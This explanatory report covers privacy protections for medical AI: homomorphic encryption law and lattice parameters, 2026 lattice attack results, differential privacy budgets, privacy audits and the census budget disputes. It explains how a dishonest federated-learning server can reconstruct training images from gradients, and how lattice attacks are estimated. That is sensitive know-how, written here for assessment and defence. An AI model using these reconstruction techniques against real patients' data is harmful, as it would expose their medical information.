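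The hospital could agree to decrypt only statistics about many patients, but a result presented as an average could be a single patient's value. To check, the hospital would need to repeat the calculation or ask for a cryptographic proof that it was done correctly. With CKKS, it would also have to add noise to the decrypted results before sharing them, since the unaltered results can expose the key.

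If the institute is reasonably likely to pass the ciphertexts to somebody who may be able to decrypt them, they count as personal data for that transfer and, indirectly, for the institute itself. They could also become personal data if a thief published the hospital's key. The institute would then have to reassess the genomes' status and check whether it had to report a breach.

If an institute receives only checked statistics, can't get the key and doesn't share the ciphertexts, it can reasonably argue that the ciphertexts are anonymous. It still has to consider cryptanalysis (breaking the encryption without the key), which the EDPB specifically mentions.

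### Sending ciphertexts abroad

EU law restricts transfers of personal data to countries where the authorities could obtain too much of it. In its 2021 recommendations, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) accepted strong encryption as an effective safeguard against such access when the recipient doesn't need to read the data, for example when it stores a backup. The keys must stay with the exporter, or with somebody it trusts in the EU or in a country with equivalent protection. The Board could not think of an effective technical safeguard for transfers to a cloud company that needs unencrypted data.

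Homomorphic encryption lets the cloud company compute on health data without decrypting them. By the Board's reasoning, a hospital should therefore be able to use a foreign server that it otherwise could not use. This may be the technique's most useful legal effect, since the cloud company's duties as a processor stay much the same.

However, the recommendations require the encryption to withstand attempts by the receiving country's authorities to break it for as long as the data must stay confidential.

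### US cloud companies and stolen ciphertexts

In the US, HHS's 2016 guidance on cloud computing treats a company that stores a hospital's encrypted records as a business associate under HIPAA, even if the company has no key. The company needs a written agreement with the hospital and must follow HIPAA's security rules. HHS points out that encryption keeps records confidential but doesn't prevent the company from losing or corrupting them. A company that also computes on the encrypted records can do at least as much damage, so it presumably has at least the same duties.

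Encryption makes more of a difference after data are stolen. HIPAA's breach notification rule covers only "unsecured" health information, so a hospital doesn't have to notify patients if the thief took only data encrypted by a method HHS accepts and didn't get the key. This exemption could often matter. Resende and colleagues cite figures showing that US breaches affecting at least 500 patients rose from around 200 in 2010 to more than 700 in 2024, when they affected almost 70% of the population.

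It is less clear whether homomorphic ciphertexts qualify. HHS refers hospitals to NIST's documents on ordinary encryption, and the one for stored data dates from 2007, two years before Gentry introduced bootstrapping. The server's operator could avoid the question by also encrypting the stored ciphertexts with ordinary encryption and keeping that key on a separate device.

The exemption also depends on what a thief can read when the data are stolen. Someone who steals encrypted genomes today could keep them until a better attack on the encryption exists, and the patients would never have been told about the theft.

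### How developers reach 128-bit security

The size of the calculation determines the first parameter, the modulus. If a model needs 12 levels and each uses a 40-bit prime, the modulus has at least 480 bits. The 2018 standard allows at most 438 bits for a ring degree of 16,384, so the developer has to use the next power of two, 32,768, which doubles the length of every polynomial.

The 438-bit limit comes from estimates of the best known attacks. An attacker can turn ciphertexts into a lattice, a regular grid of points in thousands of dimensions. The secret key and the errors correspond to an unusually short arrow between two grid points, so finding that arrow reveals the key. The usual method, called BKZ, searches the lattice in smaller blocks. Larger blocks reveal shorter arrows but take much longer to search, and by a common estimate, ten more dimensions per block multiply the time by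 about 7.6. A larger modulus makes the arrow easier to find, so smaller blocks are enough, while a higher ring degree makes it harder to find.

*Benchmarking Attacks on Learning with Errors* (Wenger, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) describes the LWE Estimator, a free program that calculates how many operations each known attack would take. Developers look for the largest modulus at which every attack still takes about 2¹²⁸ operations. For keys made of the numbers −1, 0 and 1, the largest modulus is 26 bits at a ring degree of 1,024 and 54 bits at 2,048, so its bit length grows roughly in proportion to the ring degree.

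A billion computers, each doing a billion operations per second, would need about 11 trillion years to complete an attack that requires 2¹²⁸ operations. An attack a million times faster would still take about 11 million years. The same computers would need only five minutes if the attack were reduced to 2⁶⁸ operations.

The estimates rely on simplifying assumptions, and Wenger and colleagues object that researchers rarely test them by running the attacks. They ran four attacks, including some against the parameters of ML-KEM, NIST's key-exchange standard designed to resist quantum computers. Two of the attacks took 28 to 36 hours to recover keys with 9 to 11 non-zero numbers. These results don't threaten ML-KEM, because even its smallest version uses keys of 512 numbers, of which about 350 are normally non-zero.

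Developers of homomorphic encryption often use sparse keys, which consist mostly of zeros, to make bootstrapping practical. Some proposed schemes use only 64 non-zero numbers out of 16,384. An attacker can't guess such a key, since there are about 2⁶⁶⁴ possibilities, but some attacks exploit the zeros. A developer therefore has to enter the actual key type into the security estimator. Wenger and colleagues recovered keys with far fewer zeros when the software had used a poor random number generator, a mistake that wouldn't show up in a table of parameters.

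### The quantum algorithm of November 2026

Experts expected lattice encryption to resist quantum computers as well. ACM Queue, a magazine for software engineers, described fully homomorphic encryption as "quantum-secure computing on encrypted data".

On 30 November 2026, the AI company Anthropic published four papers about lattices, with results that an internal version of its model Claude had found. Three support the security of lattice encryption, according to *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026). The fourth describes a quantum algorithm for lattices with the kind of algebraic structure that ring-LWE uses.

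Anthropic had shown the results two weeks earlier to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a group of experts. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time, leaving out less important factors, as

n^( poly(k) · log n )

Here n is the ring degree, k is the rank (the number of polynomials in the key), and poly(k) grows like some power of k. For a fixed rank, the time is quasi-polynomial in n, meaning it grows faster than any fixed power of n but far more slowly than an exponential.

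The simplest example of such growth is n^(log₂ n), which equals 2 to the power (log₂ n)². The table compares how fast the exponent (log₂ n)² grows with how fast the exponent of an ordinary exponential attack grows, if nothing else changes. It doesn't show how much computation either attack would actually take.

| Ring degree n | (log₂ n)² | Growth of this exponent since n = 256 | Growth for an exponential attack |
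|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 64 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 1.6 times | 4 times |
| 16,384 | 196 | 3.1 times | 64 times |
| 65,536 | 256 | 4 times | 256 times |

The attack is far from practical. CIRG estimates that 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and of ML-DSA, NIST's lattice-based standard for digital signatures. Older attacks need far less computation and are already impractical. Anthropic found no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, or in attacks by quantum computers on lattices without the special structure.

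NIST (2026) replied on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards, and it called for a faster move to them. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, recommends no immediate action, because the standards use ring degrees of 256 to 1,024 and the attack has an advantage only at extremely large ring degrees.

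The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was less reassuring about the theory, concluding in *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026), written before the paper came out, that ring-LWE can no longer count as hard for quantum computers. He also expected the attack to be impractical. An update quoted in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) adds that the algorithm's running time is exponential in a power of the rank. The effect on real encryption may therefore depend strongly on whether researchers can improve that part of the algorithm.

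### Why homomorphic encryption could be more exposed

CIRG, NIST and Ryan assess NIST's standards, so any conclusion about homomorphic encryption has to be inferred from the formula. None reports a break of CKKS or any other homomorphic scheme.

ML-KEM keeps the ring degree n at 256 and reaches higher security levels by raising the rank k from 2 to 4. CKKS, BFV and BGV use ring-LWE, where k is 1, so they raise n instead. The encrypted pneumonia network used an n of 65,536. Homomorphic encryption therefore combines the lowest rank with the largest rings, the conditions under which the new algorithm should improve most relative to the older attacks.

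The new quasi-polynomial attack still takes more work on a large ring than on a small one. In the table, its exponent grows fourfold between ring degrees 256 and 65,536. Homomorphic schemes use the extra security of a larger ring to allow a larger modulus, so the best older attack takes around 2¹²⁸ operations whatever the ring degree. The new attack would matter only if it took fewer operations than that, and against ML-KEM it needs far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

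The lower rank should reduce the computation an attack needs, and the large modulus might reduce it further. Ryan says that the modulus, the size of the errors and the rank all strongly affect whether an attack succeeds. A hospital can't know its security margin until somebody calculates how much computation an attack would need against actual homomorphic encryption parameters, including the factors that the formula leaves out.

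According to Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), the attack would need astronomical resources to threaten today's systems. She recommends choosing parameters with enough margin to stay secure if AI improves the attacks. Goldwasser won the Turing Award for her work on cryptography, but she also has a commercial interest because she co-founded a company that sells homomorphic encryption. Her view of the resources needed agrees with CIRG's, and her advice about parameters is sensible whether or not anyone improves this attack.

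### Attacks that need no quantum computer

CIRG separately mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time. The attacks use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption that certain logic problems take exponential time to solve.

*Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) presents what is probably an attack of this kind. ChatGPT wrote the text with a lot of prompting from the cryptographer Nigel Smart. For ring-LWE with keys made of zeros and ones, the attack divides the exponent by roughly the square root of the logarithm of the problem's size. That divisor grows very slowly, increasing by only about 40% when the size rises from ten thousand to a hundred million. The attack would outperform older ones only at astronomical sizes, and Smart does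 not claim that it is practical.

These results give hospitals a reason to leave a larger margin, but not to stop using homomorphic encryption. They would matter more if somebody found a version that needed little initial computation, because the attacker wouldn't have to wait for a quantum computer.

### Larger rings or less structure

A developer who wants a larger security margin can double the ring degree without enlarging the modulus, though this also doubles the size of ciphertexts. Going from 16,384 to 32,768 roughly doubles the exponent for older attacks, which leaves a wide margin above 128-bit security and gives good protection against better versions of those attacks. But (log₂ n)² rises only 15%, from 196 to 225, so the larger ring would add little protection against a much improved version of the quantum attack.

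A higher rank k should give better protection against the quantum algorithm, because the algorithm's running time grows quickly with k. Instead of a key made of one polynomial with 16,384 coefficients, the developer could use a key made of 16 polynomials with 1,024 coefficients each. A CKKS ciphertext would then consist of 17 short polynomials with room for 512 numbers. It would take up 8.5 times as much space per number as before, and the evaluation keys would grow too.

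Using unstructured lattices avoids the new algorithm, and CIRG considers Anthropic's other results meaningful evidence for their security. However, each number then needs its own ciphertext, which takes about 0.9 megabytes with 16,384 random values and a 438-bit modulus. An X-ray of 256 by 256 pixels would grow to 59 gigabytes, compared with 14 megabytes under ring-LWE. Aaronson asks why NIST didn't accept larger keys in exchange for less structure. That is a fair question for key exchange, but few hospitals could accept ciphertexts 4,000 times larger.

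TFHE only partly avoids relying on the ring structure. It encrypts the data without rings, but its bootstrapping keys normally use them, and an attacker who broke those keys could recover the key that decrypts the data.

Unstructured lattices also face new attacks. In *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples*, Hu (2026) proves that an ordinary computer can solve some versions of the learning with errors (LWE) problem in time roughly 2^(n / ln ln n), where n is the problem's dimension. The gain is tiny in practice, since ln ln n rises only from 1.9 to 2.6 as n goes from a thousand to a million.

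### Ciphertexts that somebody keeps

Better parameters protect only the data that a hospital encrypts after adopting them. An attacker who has already copied a ciphertext can store it until an attack becomes practical. Martin reports that officials worry about encrypted data that could still do damage if decrypted a decade from now. A child whose genome a hospital encrypts in 2026 may live into the next century, and the genome will also reveal information about that child's own children. If the encryption fails in 2056, the hospital's switch to a stronger scheme in 2040 will have helped only if no copies of the old ciphertext remain.

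Limits on storage are therefore as important as the choice of parameters. A server needs the ciphertext for only minutes or hours to classify one film, and the contract can require the company to delete the ciphertext and intermediate results afterwards. If the company complies, neither it nor a later thief will have the data to decrypt. But the hospital can't verify the deletion, so the contract doesn't protect patients from an operator that secretly makes copies. An encrypted research database has to last for years, so storing genomes in one is much riskier than using them for a single prediction.

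The hospital should set a deadline for the evaluation keys too, because an attacker who breaks them gets the secret key. Changing keys every year would limit what one successful attack reveals. In the encrypted pneumonia network, each set of keys takes up about 23 gigabytes, which is manageable once a year. A separate set for each of 10,000 patients would take up about 230 terabytes.

Other encryption around the system can also fail. In Resende and colleagues' smartwatch design, the patient can use ML-KEM to send a doctor the secret homomorphic key. Anyone who records that message and later breaks ML-KEM can decrypt all the heart data, however strong the homomorphic parameters are. Older methods may also have problems. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that AI companies have privately told US agencies about discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use. The agencies see no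 immediate and widespread threat, and Goldwasser writes that these discoveries are separate from the lattice papers.

How long an independent institute stores encrypted genomes also affects whether they legally count as personal data. Anonymous data can become personal again as attacks improve, so the EDPB recommends including a safety margin in the assessment. An attack that needs more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations is irrelevant if the institute deletes the genomes after a week, but an institute that plans to keep them for 50 years has to predict 50 years of cryptanalysis, and CIRG expects the new attack to be improved soon. That institute would be safer treating the genomes as personal data from the start.

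## Which privacy budget is small enough, and who decides

EU law asks whether the likelihood of identifying a patient is insignificant, and HIPAA asks whether the risk is very small, but neither gives a number. To connect these tests to ε, somebody has to supply the attacker's starting belief p and the highest belief q that the law will tolerate. With δ = 0, the largest acceptable ε is then

ε = ln( q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q)) )

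| What the attacker wants to know | Starting belief | Highest belief tolerated | Largest ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a woman was in the training data | 10% | 20% | 0.8 |
| Whether a woman was in the training data | 10% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Which of 1,000 candidate films was in the training data | 0.1% | 10% | 4.7 |
| Which of a million candidate films was in the training data | 0.0001% | 10% | 11.6 |

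An expert can estimate the starting belief, but the tolerated belief is a policy choice that no regulator has made. The acceptable ε also depends heavily on what the attacker is after. A hospital that only has to stop people from recovering images can use a much larger ε than one that has to hide who was in the data. Much of the dispute over ε is about which of these risks matters.

### Stopping image reconstruction with an enormous ε

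Ziller and colleagues argue that the usual analysis of differential privacy assumes an attacker whom hospitals are unlikely ever to meet. They compared three attackers:

- The worst-case attacker knows everything about the training and already has the images, so the task is only to work out which one was used.
- The relaxed attacker doesn't know the target image in advance. This attacker has a method that either returns a perfect copy or fails, and has to judge which has happened.
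- The realistic attacker runs the server in federated training and can choose the network and its settings, but has none of the images.

They calculated the risk from the first two attackers and measured the risk from the third by carrying out an attack. The dishonest server puts an extra layer in front of the network, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds a constant. The gradient for a weight then equals the gradient for the constant times the pixel's brightness, so dividing the first gradient by the second gives the brightness. For example, gradients of 0.012 and 0.02 give a brightness of 0.6. The server also sets the batch size to one, so that each gradient comes from a single image. Without noise, the server recovered nearly every image perfectly.

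The table shows the share of images at risk. For the realistic attacker, a reconstruction counted as successful if its similarity to the original was above 80%.

| Dataset | ε | Worst case | Relaxed | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadImageNet (large collection of scans) | 8 | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0% |
| | 32 | 13.2% | 4.0% | 0% |
| | 1 trillion | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| HAM10000 (10,015 skin photographs) | 8 | 1.2% | 0.04% | 0% |
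| | 20 | 22.3% | 0.8% | 0% |
| | 1 billion | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| MSD Liver (small set of CT scans) | 8 | 18.0% | 3.7% | 0% |
| | 20 | 74.2% | 27.4% | 0% |
| | 1 billion | 100% | 100% | 0% |

At the largest values of ε, the models were about as accurate as those trained without differential privacy. Ziller and colleagues conclude that it is negligent to train on sensitive data without any differential privacy, because even a guarantee that most experts call meaningless stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy.

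Even this little noise can hide an image, because it is added to every entry of the gradient, while clipping limits the length of the gradient as a whole. In the attack on the skin photographs, an ε of a billion corresponds to a noise multiplier of 0.02. Suppose an image has 224 by 224 pixels and the extra layer has ten outputs, which makes about 500,000 weights. Clipping limits the whole gradient to length C, so a typical entry is about C/700 if the gradient is spread evenly. The noise on each entry is 0.02C, about 14 times as large, so it hides the pixels.

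An attacker who already has the film can do much better by calculating the direction of its gradient and combining the evidence from all 500,000 entries. In that direction, the signal can be as large as C, which is 50 times the noise of 0.02C. The noise therefore hides the picture but does almost nothing to hide whether the patient was in the training data.

Ziller and colleagues accept this. They think membership attacks have little practical relevance because the attacker needs the patient's image. Where hiding membership is explicitly required, they recommend a smaller ε. Their argument is reasonable for a classifier trained on a general hospital's patients, but not for one trained only on patients with a particular disease, because membership then reveals the diagnosis.

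The 0% figures come from a test in which the server was stronger than most real ones, since any hospital that checked the network would notice the extra layer. With the real batch size of 3,328, the attack recovered less than 5% of the RadImageNet images even without noise. But at an ε of 10¹⁵, it still recovered 39% of the liver scans with an error of at most 10%, so the noise stops working at some point. Ziller and colleagues have not proved where that point lies, and they warn readers not to treat the results as permission to use any ε.

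### Attackers who know what a scan looks like

The server in that test divided one gradient by another and used no information about what medical images look like. Diffusion models encode such information. *Is Diffusion Model Safe?* (2024) compared a diffusion-based attack with DLG, an older gradient inversion attack. Adding noise to the gradients completely stopped DLG, but stopping the diffusion attack took more noise. The diffusion attack produced its best picture partway through, before it began to reproduce the noise as well.

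*Visual Privacy Auditing with Diffusion Models* (Schwethelm, Kaiser and colleagues, including Ziller, 2024) used a similar attack against DP-SGD. It found that how much the attack recovers depends strongly on how closely the attacker's own images resemble the target, and that existing mathematical limits on reconstruction describe this risk poorly. An attacker could learn a great deal about what a hospital's chest X-rays look like from large public collections, but probably less about a rare type of scan.

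A list of candidate images helps an attacker even more. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (2023) tested an attacker whose list includes the right image. Against networks fine-tuned on small everyday photographs, the attack succeeded almost as often as the mathematical limit allows. The worst-case column in the table is therefore a fair guide to the risk from a hospital employee or a research partner who has a copy of the films, even if it is too pessimistic for a stranger.

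### How an audit sets a lower limit on ε

A privacy audit attacks a training method to find out how much it really leaks. The auditor creates an unusual test film, trains many models with it and many without it, and asks the attacker to tell which is which. Differential privacy limits how often the attacker can be right, so the attacker's success shows how large ε must be:

ε ≥ ln( (true positive rate − δ) / false positive rate )

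Suppose the auditor trains 1,000 models with the film and 1,000 without. The attacker flags 300 (30%) of the first group and 20 (2%) of the second. With a negligible δ, the formula gives ln 15, or about 2.7. After allowing for chance, the auditor can be about 95% confident that ε is at least 2.2. This result is consistent with a promise of ε = 8, but if the developer promised ε = 1, the promise is false, most likely because of a mistake in the software.

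The number of models also limits what an audit can detect. Even if the attacker were right about all 2,000 models, the auditor could conclude only that ε is at least 5.6, because the true false positive rate could still be as high as 0.4% after no false positives in 1,000 trials. Showing that ε is above 8 would take about 11,000 models of each kind, so an audit with 1,000 of each can't distinguish ε = 8 from no privacy. Auditors can save computing time by using a single training run, randomly including or leaving out each of many test films, and counting how many of those choices the attacker guesses correctly.

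If the attack fails, the lower limit on ε is zero, which doesn't rule out any value. The attack may have been weak. Someone who tested noisy gradients only with DLG would have missed the leakage that the diffusion attack revealed. The test film may also be less vulnerable than some real patient's film, and a later attacker may know more than the auditor did.

Cyffers adds that attack tests are more credible when independent teams run them than when the people who designed the defence do. InstaHide's designers went on promoting the privacy of their method, which was meant to disguise training images, after other researchers had fully reconstructed the data. A hospital that relies on attack tests should therefore pay someone outside the project to run them, and repeat them when better attacks appear.

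### Whether ε is clear enough to use

Cyffers argues that developers and officials can already use ε, and that complaints about how hard it is to choose drive them towards worse methods. She attributes the difficulty to privacy itself. The same fact can be harmless in one setting and damaging in another, so any measure of risk has to be interpreted in context. She compares ε with accuracy, which people still measure even though few could say how much a medical classifier needs without working through the false alarms and missed cases. She wants anyone who claims to protect data without differential privacy to justify the claim, instead of leaving researchers to break each new method.

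She does not propose a legal maximum. She thinks the order of magnitude of ε matters more than its exact value, and that what the guarantee covers matters most. Her comparison with accuracy is persuasive, but orders of magnitude are too coarse for the legal tests. The guarantee considerably limits how certain an attacker can become at ε = 1 and hardly does so at ε = 8, although these values are less than an order of magnitude apart.

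Domingo-Ferrer, one of the researchers who consider membership inference a weak threat, is among the critics who reject the compromise altogether. They argue that a small ε makes a model useless and a large ε makes the guarantee meaningless. With a large ε, they say, the developer has only added noise, as statisticians did long before differential privacy, and has to measure the protection afterwards.

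The second half of this criticism is right about very large values. In Ziller and colleagues' study, the mathematical limit on reconstruction at an ε of a billion was 100%, so only the attack test gave evidence of protection. The first half is true of some tasks but too sweeping for medicine. Cyffers reports that the best fully private model at ε = 8 correctly classifies 39.2% of a standard set of everyday photographs, compared with around 90% without privacy. However, chest X-ray models with suitable pretraining lost only about five points of AUC at ε = 1 per film.

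Many developers choose ε by finding the value at which their model becomes useful. Tertulino and Alencar describe their ε of 13.4 for heart disease prediction as putting usefulness first. That is a sensible way to design an experiment, but whether a model is legally anonymous depends on how likely identification is, not on how accurate the model would be with a smaller ε. If no acceptable ε gives a useful model, a hospital can still use one with a larger ε under data protection law, provided it has a legal basis and controls access.

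### A mathematical version of singling out

In a 2014 opinion, EU regulators judged that k-anonymity removes the risk of singling out a person, but said only that differential privacy may do so. Cohen and Nissim reach the opposite conclusion in *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out* (2019).

Cohen and Nissim define singling out as finding a description that fits exactly one person in the data. Some descriptions do this by luck. In a group of 365 people, "born on 15 March" fits exactly one person about 37% of the time, and an attacker can guess it without seeing any data. Cohen and Nissim therefore count only descriptions so specific that they would probably fit nobody in the dataset. The attacker succeeds if the published data lets them find such a description that fits exactly one person much more often than they would by luck.

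Suppose a hospital publishes a k-anonymous table in which every patient shares all the listed details with at least four others. If the table has many columns, the details shared by one group of five can be so specific that they would fit almost nobody else in the population. The attacker takes that description and adds an arbitrary condition that a fifth of people meet, such as a telephone number ending in 3 or 8. The chance that exactly one of the five patients meets it is

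5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 41%

The attacker has singled out a patient, although the hospital followed the rule correctly.

Differential privacy prevents this because no patient's data can have much effect on the description an attacker comes up with. Suppose the description would fit a random person with probability w. The chance that it fits a particular patient in the data is at most e^ε · w + δ, since replacing her record with a stranger's would change the probabilities by no more than that. For n patients, the chance that it fits any of them is therefore at most

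n · (e^ε · w + δ)

With 50,000 patients, ε = 1, and both w and δ at one in a billion, this is about 0.02%, compared with the 0.005% chance the attacker would have by luck alone.

At ε = 8, the same formula gives 15%, so the result doesn't show that differential privacy prevents singling out at every budget. The theorem concerns descriptions that become ever rarer while ε stays fixed, so a hospital has to put its own numbers into the formula. The argument also treats patients as independent draws from a population, which is wrong for relatives. Cohen and Nissim acknowledge that their definition may not prevent singling out in every context, and that singling out is only one way for privacy to fail. A classifier could pass their test and still reveal that a particular woman was in its training data.

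Their paper is more useful as a criticism of k-anonymity than as a way to choose ε. It shows that regulators can misjudge a technique when they define a risk only in words. The EDPB's 2026 draft still defines its version of the risk, record isolation, in words.

### The budget for the 2020 US census

US law forbids the Census Bureau from publishing data that identifies respondents. In December 2018 the Bureau announced that it would use differential privacy for the 2020 census, so it had to choose ε for the whole country. According to the Bureau's *New DAS Phase*, a committee made up entirely of senior career executives was responsible for that choice.

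To test the committee's choices in public, the Bureau applied the method to 2010 census data and released the results so that users could compare them with the original figures. The Census Bureau's *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021) gives the budgets for the first five releases and mentions more than 600 experimental runs. The Census Bureau (2021) announced the final budget in June of that year.

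| Release | ε for people | ε for housing | Total ε | Largest change in an attacker's odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First four test releases | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 90 times |
| Test release, April 2021 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 12.2 | 200,000 times |
| Final redistricting data | 17.14 | 2.47 | 19.61 | 330 million times |

The budget rose because data users asked for more accuracy, particularly for tribal areas, small towns, and statistics on race and ethnicity. The committee refused some requests, including one for nearly perfect figures on single city blocks. The total of 19.61 covers only the data for drawing electoral districts, and the committee set separate parameters for the Census Bureau's next major file.

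An ε of 19.61 gives a very weak formal guarantee. But the census is an imperfect comparison for hospitals, because being in a cancer dataset is a secret, unlike being counted in a census. The Bureau also divided the total among many statistics, so each one has much more noise than the total suggests. A hospital could reasonably copy the Bureau's procedure of making test releases and publishing its reasons, but it shouldn't cite 19.61 as an officially approved level of privacy for patients.

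### What the courts decided

No court has ruled on whether the census privacy budget was too large or too small. Alabama sued in March 2021, before the Census Bureau had settled on a final budget. Alabama Daily News reported that the judges dismissed claims that differential privacy was unconstitutional and would produce inaccurate data, but let claims about the Bureau's decision-making go ahead. The court refused to block the method, and the case ended that September without a final decision on the remaining claims, according to *Alabama v. U.S. Dep't of Commerce II (Raimondo)* (2021) in Justin Levitt's Guide to Drawing the Electoral Lines.

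Two Republican groups in Florida and their presidents sued in September 2025, and a member of Congress later joined them. They objected to differential privacy and to imputation, the practice of estimating the number of people at addresses that never responded. In February 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida dismissed the case, *University of South Florida College Republicans v. Secretary of Commerce* (2026), because the plaintiffs had missed a four-year deadline. The plaintiffs dropped differential privacy from their next complaint and challenged only imputation. The court dismissed that complaint too in July, and the Department of Justice's *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm* shows that the appeal to the Supreme Court concerns only imputation.

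### The 2026 ban on noise in official statistics

*Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order from the Secretary of Commerce that took effect on 4 June, bars the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from adding noise to any statistics they publish, whatever the ε. They must instead make figures less detailed, for example by rounding or grouping them, and may withhold figures only as a last resort.

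The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) says that noise had raised concerns about accuracy and trust. The published 2020 data will not change. The Bureau plans to release test data for the 2030 census in mid-2027 and to finish changing its largest annual survey by 2029. It warns that the permitted methods can reduce the detail available for small areas and groups.

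Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) objects that the order overrides the agencies' technical experts and took effect without public comment. Dwork (2026) argues in *An American privacy emergency*, a protest that many other researchers signed, that the order will make statistics less useful, weaken privacy protection or do both.

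Her post uses two towns, North Bend and South Bend, that have one brewery and one bottling company each. Suppose the agency never publishes a figure for a single business, only totals for pairs: 40 employees in South Bend, 45 in the two breweries, and 35 in the two publicly owned businesses, which are the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler. Anyone can then calculate the number of employees at the North Bend brewery:

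(45 + 35 − 40) / 2 = 20

Grouping has no equivalent of ε for measuring how much the published totals reveal together. A larger ε, or more noise in less important tables, could have addressed users' legitimate complaints about accuracy. The order instead removes the only method that would let the Bureau calculate the total risk.

The order doesn't apply to hospitals, clinical models or HIPAA's expert determination, but it shows how easily a privacy budget can be overturned when it rests only on an agency's policy. Career officials had spent years choosing the census budget in public before one cabinet member ended the practice with a document of about two pages.

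### A ceiling, a review or a register

A regulator that wanted to include ε in health data rules could set a fixed maximum, let experts judge each case, or require developers to publish the ε values they use.

| | Fixed ceiling | Case-by-case review | Public register |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the hospital must do | Stay below a set ε and δ | Persuade an expert or a regulator | Publish ε, δ and what they cover |
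| Main advantage | Cheap and predictable | Fits the data and the likely attackers | Outsiders can compare and test models |
| Main weakness | The same ε can mean very different risks | Slow, and experts may disagree | Doesn't stop a weak model from being released |

Ziller and colleagues found that, at ε = 8 and the same δ, the worst-case risk of reconstruction was 0.04% for the large collection of scans and 18% for the small set of liver scans. A single ceiling on ε low enough to protect patients in the small dataset would make models trained on the large one less accurate while adding little protection, at least against reconstruction.

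A ceiling also gives developers a reason to make ε look small. Cyffers describes several ways to do this without improving protection. Developers can leave the pretraining data out of the calculation, or protect only the diagnosis and treat the rest of the record as public. In federated training, they can choose which attackers the guarantee covers. If 100 participants each add enough noise for ε = 10 against the server, the same noise gives an ε of about 1 against people who see only the combined result. A usable ceiling would have to fix δ, count all of a patient's records together, and state which attackers the guarantee covers.

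The law already requires case-by-case review, which can take account of a rare disease or a recipient who holds the original films. But a small hospital may not be able to afford a good expert, and a developer can look for a lenient one. Without published decisions, nobody can tell whether two experts apply the same standard.

A register would help with that, and with the inconsistent reporting that Mohammadi and colleagues found in medical studies. Each entry could include the same details that an expert documents under HIPAA. The noise multiplier and the batch size are especially useful, since the success of known attacks depends more directly on them than on ε. Publishing these details doesn't weaken the guarantee, which holds even if the attacker knows them.

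A register could also help hospitals add up the privacy loss from separate projects. Finding one patient's exact total would require a list of which patients were in which datasets, and that list would be sensitive. A hospital can avoid needing that list by adding up ε for every registered model that used its records, which gives an upper limit on each patient's total.

The three options work better together than separately. A regulator could set a low default, such as ε = 1 per patient with a δ far below one divided by the number of patients, and accept models under it after checking the software. For a model above the default, the hospital would need an expert's assessment and independent attack tests, and it could not cite ε alone as proof of anonymity. Both kinds of model would go into the register.

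The Data Foundation's *Department of Commerce's Order on Disclosure Avoidance* recommends a clear line between policy decisions and technical ones. For a clinical model, the policy decision is how sure an attacker may become about a patient, and how many missed diagnoses are acceptable to maintain that limit. The developer shouldn't make that decision alone, because patients bear both the loss of privacy and the missed diagnoses. A data protection authority or a health data access body could make it after consulting patients and doctors, then leave specialists to work out the corresponding ε.
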